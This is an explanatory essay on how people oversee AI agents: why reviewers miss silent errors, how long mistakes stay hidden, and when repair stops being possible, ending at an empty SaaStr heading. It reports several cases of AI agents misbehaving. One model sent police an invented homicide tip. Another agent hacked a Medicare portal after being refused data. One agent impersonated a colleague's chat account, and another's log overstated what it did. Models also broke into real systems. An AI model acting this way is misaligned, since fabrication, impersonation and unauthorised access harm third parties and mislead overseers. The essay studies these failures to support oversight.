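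In signal detection terms, the programmers' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 and their criterion (c) about 0.3. They weren't good at telling correct assertions from wrong ones, and they leaned towards accepting assertions. Half of these assertions were wrong, though the programmers may not have known that.

One function listed the numbers that two lists had in common. The assertion for checking its output was wrong because it would reject a correct output if a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who judged this assertion noticed the error, although a single example with such a repeated number would have revealed it.

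Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that made it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. A counterexample proves that an assertion is wrong, but these programmers mostly looked for one only after something had made them suspicious, and a silent error gives them little reason to look.

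The same thing happens outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser and shows a long written trace of its actions next to screenshots.

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got to the right answer.

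The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. To notice it, anyone else would have had to think of residents' prices unprompted and then look for an assumption that the agent had never pointed out.

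Some flaws survive a review because the user notices them and accepts them. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on, which makes it harder to say what a perfect reviewer would have caught.

### Whether a visible failure makes people more alert

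An obvious mistake can make a reviewer suspicious of whatever comes next. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

The experiment gives only weak evidence that this lasts. Participants caught about 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure in the same round of tasks, and 40% of those that came after. They caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that immediately followed a visible failure, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

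This looks like a burst of alertness that one success was enough to end, but Dissanayake and colleagues suggest caution. The one-in-11 figure comes from only six people. The drop is also oddly large. If the alertness had simply worn off, these people should have gone back to catching about 39%, but they caught 9%. Differences in task difficulty didn't account for the gap, so these six may have been less careful or less skilled than the rest.

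Feedback seems to have helped more. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three functions had performed. The share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They did extra checking about as often as before, but more of it was relevant, and they recognised more of the errors it exposed. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

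Practice could account for part of the improvement. And when an agent makes a silent error, its user seldom gets such feedback, with a list of the failed tasks an hour later.

### Evidence that would show the error

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make action traces easier to review. Participants saw tasks the agent had already finished and judged whether its answers were correct. They had the full trace and one of three summaries: a flowchart of the steps in order, a written explanation of the answer with links to screenshots, or a specification of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed.

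Participants recognised nine of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The specification also took the longest to review, and some people found it confusing because it separated the answer from the steps that led to it.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps it followed "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another said they could have followed a similar process themselves.

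Evidence helps distinguish a right answer from a wrong one only if it is more likely to appear with one than with the other. A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent got the answer right, because an agent can produce one for almost any task, and most of the steps in a failed attempt may be fine. The aquarium plan, for example, would have looked much the same with the real youth price in it. Sensible plans still persuade people because when a colleague describes a sensible way of doing a job, the job has usually gone well.

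Suppose that an agent gets 80% of its answers right, and that its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. When the process looks reasonable, the chance that the answer is right is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

So after reading the whole trace, the reviewer should be only one percentage point more confident than before. Suppose the reviewer instead looks up the youth price, which the agent's figure would match for 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A match raises the chance that the answer is right to more than 97%. Looking up one price may also take less time than reading the trace.

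Another weakness of an action trace as evidence is that it seldom shows what the agent left out. In the task about tuna recipes, the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the appetizer section, an omission that doesn't appear in a list of its actions. One participant in the second study complained that an agent's citations push the reader down the same path the agent took, when other sources might give a different answer.

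A trace can also be wrong about what the agent did. One participant asked the agent to add some side dishes to a pizza order and read in the log that it had added three items. The participant believed this, but the agent had added only two.

The final state of the work is better evidence, but only if the reviewer checks the part that could be wrong. If the sports shop's owner had counted the customer records, the total would have fallen by the expected 1,200 no matter which customers the agent had deleted. A search for someone who bought skis in January would have shown the mistake.

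### Shortcuts that developers use

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve worked for the same large company as the researchers. Some reviewed very carefully, and one reported reading and approving every line, but several relied on substitutes for reading the code.

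Some users review the agent's plan instead of its work. Developers who had agreed on a good plan tended to assume that the agent had followed it. One said that what the agent did in between didn't matter, and that they would just look at the plan and raise anything they disliked. But a sound plan doesn't show what happened when the agent carried it out.

Many also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This can work well when the tests are good. One developer argued that with a complete set of tests, people could stop reading the code and concentrate on the tests. But somebody has to check that the tests cover everything that matters, so the reviewer still has to think of what could go wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, every silent error passed the automatic checks. One participant who ran them said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".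 Another noticed that the supplied example didn't cover a requirement about capital letters, tested it and found the error.

Agents can write tests too, and some participants in that experiment asked the agent to check its own work or handle the edge cases. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but if the agent has misunderstood the request, it may write tests that contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass them.

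One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. How much their agreement should count depends on how independent their mistakes are. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But two agents might easily both read "inactive customer" as someone who hasn't ordered for six months, and on a request like that their agreement adds very little assurance.

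Developers also skimmed changes for anything that looked odd. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. That seems fair for a throwaway prototype, and several of the developers saved their looser reviews for such projects.

### Reading the evidence

A reviewer can produce the right evidence and still miss what it means. This happened in five of the 71 silent-error tasks. For instance, someone could charge a member £40, refund it, see that the balance is still £40 and assume that the program records refunds somewhere else.

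Programming skill seems to help users correct an agent's mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which fits the finding from Claude Code sessions that knowing the subject matters more than knowing the tool.

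But Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice at writing assertions predicted how well people judged them. Skill may therefore help with some kinds of evidence more than others.

Agents make this problem worse by letting people produce work they couldn't have done alone. One of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another said that when the agent used an unfamiliar software library, they usually had to trust it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about software development with AI, 93% agreed that AI had at least once solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand at the time.

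### Confidence after a review

Reviewers who miss a mistake are usually still confident in the work. After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were that the function met all its requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent error remained (79%), participants chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. It hardly changed in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen which of their earlier functions had failed.

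People normally stop checking when they feel sure. If they feel equally sure whether or not the work contains an error, they can't use that feeling to decide when to stop.

Asking participants instead how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Their ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for errors they caught and 3.5 for errors they missed. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other, ten gave a higher rating to the task where they caught the error. The ratings were much less useful for comparing people, since those who generally called themselves thorough didn't necessarily check more. Finding a mistake also gives someone a good reason to consider the review thorough afterward.

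Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they caught it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish the people who caught errors from those who didn't.

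A better display can increase people's confidence without helping them catch more mistakes. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the specification, which had done best in their second. It listed each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, linked it to the relevant step and screenshot, and also listed the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

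Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old.

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements with the new display came from right answers that people had rejected with the old one. So the new display doesn't seem to have helped people catch more errors, although it may have helped them catch the same number faster. With 12 participants, all of this is uncertain. The data are compatible with no real gain in speed, and the increase in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance.

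The green ticks probably explain some of the participants' confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A person who has confirmed three sums may feel entitled to more confidence, even if one of the numbers being added was wrong.

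Written explanations had a similar effect on Kaufman and colleagues' programmers. Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary English. Accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgements. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people judged 54% of the assertions correctly, compared with 63% when there was no comment, yet they were more confident. That drop could be chance, but people were clearly less accurate with incomplete comments than with accurate ones.

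### Watching the agent while it works

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that an error may be easy to see when the agent makes it but invisible in the final result. For example, if an agent sorts the names in a spreadsheet but not the phone numbers beside them, the names and numbers no longer match. A user watching the agent can see that only the names move, but the finished sheet looks like a normal list.

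Few of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched their agents closely, and most never read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little time to step in and little to gain. Two said that correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and people may behave differently with agents that work for hours.

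Watching can narrow a person's attention as well. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages that try to manipulate visitors, for instance with a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item in the shopping basket. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recorded videos. They could pause the video, let it run to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed.

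People supervising an agent avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone. They did equally well on four, which everyone avoided in both conditions, and worse on two. The largest gain was with settings that were already switched on, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising. Only about ten people faced each kind of manipulation in each condition, so one or two people could account for the smaller differences.

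Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without identifying it. When the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them, they stopped the task. That is a useful habit, but these participants lost nothing by stopping, because they didn't need whatever the agent was trying to buy. Some of the improvement may also be due to Operator itself, which Tang and colleagues had chosen because it avoided more manipulations than the other agents they tested.

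Participants seemed to see less of the page when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but their comments also suggest that they saw less. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones". Another approved a purchase, then went back to the website and realised that they wouldn't have chosen that product.

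The split screen, which showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, made reviewing harder. Eight people said they switched between the two and often missed things. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did. While they were working out whether it had picked the cheapest product, they weren't looking for a misleading price.

Supervising more of an agent's work may not make people much better at repairing its mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on their ability to correct them.

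### How tiring it is to check

Checking an agent's work also takes effort, which can offset some of the effort the agent saves. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with understanding code increased programmers' workload, regardless of the code's length or the programmers' experience. They still had to understand the code themselves, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own.

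The experiment in *When Help Hurts*, by Fan, Liu and colleagues, had a more mixed result, according to a review of the paper on the CHI 2026 map. Sixty people did three Python tasks with different kinds of AI assistance or with none. The assistants reduced workload, made people faster and improved their code, but stress and fatigue rose over the session. The work of checking seemed to explain part of the rise. The researchers estimated this work from signs such as failed runs, long pauses, rewritten code and switching between windows.

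These signs reflect more than checking, because people also pause and rewrite when a task is difficult, and difficult tasks are tiring in any case. The two studies also don't necessarily conflict. An assistant that writes code does work the programmer would otherwise have to do, while one that explains existing code leaves the programmer with most of the work.

Each correction an agent makes gives the user more to review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code. If a piece of work takes 20 minutes to review and needs three rounds of corrections, a developer who rereads everything each time spends 80 minutes on it. Several developers also said the agent's code was slower to read than their own because they hadn't written it.

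Only 25% of the people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. A developer who reads all of the first version may well be skimming by the fourth, which is the version they keep.

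## How long mistakes stay unnoticed

A reviewer who misses a mistake and feels sure of the work has no reason to look again. The mistake then stays in place until something else draws attention to it, which can take seconds or months.

### How mistakes come to light

In 1994, the psychologist Abigail Sellen published a study of everyday errors recorded in diaries, and sorted the ways people had caught them. Some people noticed the act itself, as when a typist feels a finger land on the wrong key. Some noticed an unexpected result, such as coffee that tasted of salt. Others found that they couldn't go any further, like someone trying to open the front door with the office key. If none of these happens, another person has to find the mistake. Diaries can't show how often errors are never noticed, because people can't record errors they don't discover.

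Mistakes are usually harder to notice when a user delegates a task to an agent. The user doesn't perform the act, so they can't feel it going wrong, and they can compare the result with their expectations only if they look at it. Software blocks some impossible actions, such as a payment from an empty account, but deleting 1,200 customer records is a valid database request. Other people may notice a mistake first. A customer who receives someone else's invoice can see at once that it's wrong, but the shop finds out only if the customer reports it.

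A user who notices that something is wrong must also work out what happened. In their introduction to a 1994 collection of research on how people handle errors, Dieter Zapf and James Reason treated detecting an error, explaining it and recovering from it as separate steps. The sports shop owner who found the ski customers gone in November might well have blamed a faulty search or a software update before remembering a clean-up two months earlier.

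### Slips and mistaken intentions

In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason distinguished slips, in which a person means to do the right thing but does something else, from errors in the intention itself. Clicking "Delete" while reaching for "Archive" is a slip. If someone deletes a folder because they wrongly believe a copy exists elsewhere, they do what they meant to do, but the error is in the intention.

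Slips are easier to notice because people can compare what they did with what they intended. When the intention itself is mistaken, that comparison shows nothing wrong. The person needs some other standard, such as knowledge of a better plan, but they would probably have followed a better plan if they had known of one.

Reason pooled a few studies that had counted both slips and mistakes. People caught about 86% of their slips, 73% of the mistakes they made by applying the wrong rule, and 71% of those they made while reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. They missed both types of mistake about twice as often as slips (27% and 29%, compared with 14%).

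In a 1984 study, David Woods analysed 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear power crews. The crews caught half of their errors in carrying out actions, but none of their errors in diagnosing the state of the plant. Only people who came to the problem fresh noticed the diagnostic errors. The crews tended to stick with their first diagnosis and explain away readings that contradicted it.

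When an agent misreads a request, it follows a mistaken plan, but the user knows what was intended. In the sports shop, the agent planned to delete everyone who hadn't ordered for six months and did exactly that, so nothing in its own records would have looked wrong. The owner knew what "inactive" was supposed to mean and could have recognised the mistake as easily as a slip, but only by seeing which customers had been deleted. If the owner had also believed that six months without an order meant a lost customer, nobody would have had reason to think the deletions were wrong until the ski season began.

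### What lengthens the delay with agents

People who do a job by hand also check it without meaning to. Someone deleting 1,200 customer records one at a time would see the names and probably stop by the fifth person who had bought ski boots in January. A user who has delegated the job is usually busy with something else.

A user who is still waiting for a result will eventually ask what happened to it. If the agent reports success and the user believes the job is done, the user no longer has that reason to come back.

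The effect of a mistake may also be in a system that nobody is looking at. Suppose an agent tidies an email account by creating a filter that archives every message containing the word "statement". The inbox looks emptier, as the user wanted, and nothing on the screen shows that a supplier's statements are being archived too. Because a missing message is harder to notice than an odd one, the user finds out only when the supplier calls about an unpaid bill.

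Finally, the delay depends on when somebody next needs the data. If people use it every T days on average, and each use has a chance q of exposing the mistake, then

expected delay = T / q

If staff open a list every day and have a one-in-ten chance of spotting the problem each time, the mistake lasts about ten days on average, or about ten months if they open the list once a month. The formula assumes that every use is equally likely to expose the mistake. That wasn't true in the sports shop, where the owner could have written to cyclists every week in September and October without needing a ski customer's address.

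### Which mistakes survive a review

Reviewers mostly catch obvious mistakes. The ones they miss tend to look like good work, so those mistakes are likely to be hard to notice later too.

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes. Without review, the 80 obvious ones would go unnoticed for two days on average, and the 20 subtle ones for 60 days. A reviewer catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, which leaves 8 obvious and 16 subtle mistakes. Subtle mistakes now make up two thirds of the total instead of a fifth, and the average delay before discovery has risen from 13.6 days to about 41.

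The review removed 76 mistakes but cut the total time that mistakes spent undiscovered by only 28%, from 1,360 days to 976. A company that improves its reviews may even see its average detection delay get longer, because the mistakes left are the difficult ones. This could be misread as declining vigilance.

Measured delays leave out mistakes nobody has found yet. A company that has used agents for a year can't have recorded a delay of more than a year, so a mistake that takes three years to surface isn't in its average.

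### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island on its way from Bermuda to Boston, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage largely from the crew's testimony.

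The autopilot steered by the position it received from a GPS unit. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading, and so can't correct for a sideways push from wind or current. The unit gave a one-second series of chirps. From then on, its three-inch-high display showed SOL, for a lost satellite position, and DR, for dead reckoning.

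The GPS unit could also have set off a louder alarm elsewhere, but nobody had connected one. It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer hadn't programmed the autopilot to detect the mark. The autopilot had an alarm for when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead reckoning, but once both devices were using dead reckoning, their positions agreed and the alarm didn't sound.

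The ship left Bermuda at about noon on 9 June and ran aground at 22:25 the next day. The fault lasted about 33 and a half hours, though one passage of the report puts the departure at 14:00, which would make the fault two hours shorter. During that time, wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of half a mile an hour.

The watch officers all testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant and hadn't seen them on the display. They plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour using the GPS unit, so the chart always showed the ship on course. A separate Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, could have exposed the fault. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C put the ship only about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was about 14 miles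 off course by then, and in a different direction. Perhaps he remembered what he expected to see, as some pilots in the flight simulator experiments did.

That evening there were several more cues:

| Time | What the crew could notice | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appeared where they expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer couldn't see it in the glare of the sun, but told the master that the ship had passed the buoy |
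| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |
| 20:42 | Fishermen radioed a cruise ship that was in an unusual place for one | Someone, possibly the second officer, asked the fishermen to change channels |
| 21:45 and 22:00 | The next buoy hadn't appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
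| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and took no action |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | The second officer took over the steering by hand |

Some of these cues were weaker than they look in a table. The radar target appeared at the expected time, bearing and distance. The fishermen's call in English conveyed no urgency, and they discussed the ship being in the wrong place only among themselves, in Portuguese. The red lights were better evidence, because Nantucket has tall radio towers with flashing red lights. The towers are about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, generally too far away to be seen from a ship on the correct route.

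The missing buoy was even stronger evidence that the ship was off track, but the second officer reported seeing the buoy anyway. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar hadn't picked it up. Like Woods's nuclear crews, he interpreted the contrary evidence to fit what he already believed, when it should have made him doubt that belief.

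The master seemed careful. He visited or telephoned the bridge repeatedly, asked about the buoys and looked at the chart and the radar map. But the chart and the map both relied on the GPS unit, so checking them five times gave him hardly more information than checking them once. When the ship veered, he ran to the bridge and switched on the second radar, which didn't depend on the GPS. Within minutes, he saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

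Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. One accident can't show how often crews miss such evidence, because a crew that spots a loose cable on the first afternoon doesn't appear in accident reports.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

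Two cases that AI companies disclosed in 2026 also involved delays of nearly three months. These delays consist of the time to detection, which ends when the agent's operator recognises what the agent did, and the time to disclosure, which runs from then until the operator tells the people affected.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit sending forms. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case"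 and claimed to have seen someone in the area who matched the description, although the page didn't describe the killer.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, which had kept it from being forwarded to them. The spam label hadn't led anyone to recognise where the tip had come from. A website that invites tips from the public presumably receives many false ones, so another wouldn't have stood out.

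The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune doesn't give the date when Anthropic noticed the submission, so it isn't clear how much of the 81 days passed before detection and how much between detection and disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

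### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

The dates are clearer for a breach by an OpenAI agent because the Australian government released emails and messages about it in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

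| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

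The security team found the breach by 12 August, so OpenAI took at most 54 days to detect it and at least another 29 to disclose it.

Even after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the people who needed to know didn't hear immediately. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public, and staff saw the email about 35 hours later in a daily check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised the company's response. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and acknowledges that it should have handled its response better.

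OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Such searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

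The supervisors in these cases were companies running tests, so the delays don't measure how long an ordinary user takes to notice a mistake. An ordinary user could notice sooner because they need the result. The owner of a sports shop eventually needs the customer list, whereas probably nobody at Anthropic was waiting to hear from the Philadelphia police. But an ordinary user could also take longer, because the companies kept detailed records and had staff and software to search them. In Philadelphia and Australia, the organisations with the most reason to care learned what had happened from the company responsible. A small business whose agent emails the wrong person may never do the search that would lead it to tell those affected.

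### How soon agents recognise their own errors

An agent that noticed its own errors could shorten the delay considerably. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs by agents that browsed the web or worked in desktop programs. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without help. In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

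The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks. Recognising the error typically took about one step. But Duan and colleagues could time only the errors from which agents recovered, which makes the agents look faster than they are. In the web tasks, agents recovered from just 33% of errors, so most errors were still uncorrected when the run ended. In the desktop tasks they recovered from 55%, so about nine tenths of those recoveries had to happen before half of all errors were resolved. The slowest recovery took 78 steps.

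Newer models may recover from errors more often. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, while text typed in the wrong box shows up in the next screenshot, an agent that has misread the request sees no sign of its error, because each screenshot matches its plan.

Users who see an agent correct itself also can't assume that it will complete the task. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every marked error, but in only 18% of the runs where they recovered from only some, slightly below the 21% for runs where they recovered from none.

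## When a late discovery can no longer be repaired

An agent that catches an error within a few steps can usually still fix it, but a person who finds the error weeks later may have fewer options or none.

### Restoring, compensating, or neither

Restoring means putting something back as it was before the action, for example by copying a deleted file from a backup. If the copy is complete and nothing else has changed since, the mistake leaves almost no trace.

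Compensating means taking a new action that offsets the effect of the first. If a shop's agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier can refund the second payment, but if the refund comes a fortnight later, the shop has still been short of that money for two weeks. A correction sent after a wrong email also compensates, though only for the people who read it.

Some effects are beyond both kinds of repair. If an agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget them. If it leaks a password, the owner can change the password to make the leaked copy useless, but that doesn't undo anything an intruder has already done with it.

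A single task can have both reversible and irreversible effects. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent remains public. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. An administrator could change the account name back, but the recipient might already have read the message.

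Compensation also requires knowing who was affected. The sports shop can't write to its ski customers to apologise, because their addresses were in the deleted records.

### How a recovery window closes

The simplest way to lose the chance of repair is for the last good backup to expire, as the shop's did in early October. After that, every remaining backup was a copy of the damaged list.

Payments also become harder to reverse over time. A shop can often cancel a card payment on the same day, before it settles. If an agent has paid the wrong person and the payment has settled, the shop has to get the money back from someone who may already have spent it.

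Other people may also act on the wrong information. Suppose an agent records a delivery of 100 pairs of skis as 10, and the buyer orders another 90. Correcting the number before the order would have taken a minute, but now the shop has 90 extra pairs to send back.

Repair tends to get harder for some time before it becomes impossible, because later work can make even a good backup awkward to use. If the shop's owner had discovered the deletion on 20 September, restoring the whole database from the 31 August backup would have erased almost three weeks of new orders. The owner would have had to copy only the missing customers into the current database, which takes longer and needs more skill. The backup might also contain the details of someone who had asked the shop on 10 September to delete them.

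An agent can itself rule out repair during a task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from tests of coding agents. The agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' lost work, which survives only in old, disconnected parts of that history. Removing the passwords means discarding old parts of the history, so an agent that does this first permanently destroys the lost work.

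### The chance of finding a mistake in time

A simple model shows how the detection delay and the recovery window interact. Suppose a mistake that nobody has found yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however long it has already been there. Discovery times then follow an exponential distribution. If the average delay is T and the recovery window is W, then

P(found in time) = 1 − exp(−W/T)

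| Recovery window | Average delay of 1 day | Average delay of 10 days | Average delay of 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 86% | 18% | 3% |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | 95% | 39% |
| 90 days | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 78% |

If the window for repair is as long as the average delay before discovery, users still discover 37% of mistakes too late to repair them, because some delays are much longer than average.

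A mistake becomes irreparable only if the user also misses it at approval. If the chance of that is m, then

P(irreparable) = m × exp(−W/T)

In Anthropic's study, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so m would be 0.864. With the shop's 30-day backups and an average delay of 60 days, about 52% of mistakes like the one in the shop would be impossible to repair. With an average delay of ten days, about 4% would be.

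The formula uses W and T only as a ratio, so keeping backups for twice as long helps as much as finding mistakes twice as fast. Either change would reduce the 52% to 32%. To get the same result from better approvals, the owner would have to catch about 48% of mistakes instead of 13.6%. Keeping backups of a small shop's customer list for another month is probably much easier.

The formula also shows why a review can catch most mistakes and still miss most of the irreparable ones. In the earlier example, the reviewer caught 76 of the 100 mistakes but only four of the 20 subtle ones, which took 60 days on average to surface. With a 30-day repair window, about 12 mistakes would become irreparable without the review and about 10 with it.

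### Where the model goes wrong

Some mistakes are never found. If the owner would never notice one in five, the chance of finding a mistake in time falls from 39% to 31%. An unnoticed mistake can still do harm. The shop might sell fewer skis that winter, and the owner might blame the weather.

The assumption that discovery is equally likely every day also fails for a seasonal business like the shop, where the chance of discovery in September was close to zero, not 39%. If the delay is always exactly 60 days, a 30-day window never helps and a 61-day window always does, but the formula gives only 64% for the 61-day window.

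For data like this, the average delay is less useful than the longest gap between uses. If the owner had asked for the clean-up in March, the mistake could have gone unnoticed for eight months. An extra copy kept for a year would still exist by then, but the shop would also keep personal details for longer, including those of people who had asked it to delete them.

The model also counts a mistake as repaired as soon as someone finds it. In practice, the user has to work out what happened and complete the repair, or at least secure the backup, before the window closes. If that takes five days, the user has to find the mistake in the first 25 days of a 30-day window.

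### SaaStr and the rollback that worked

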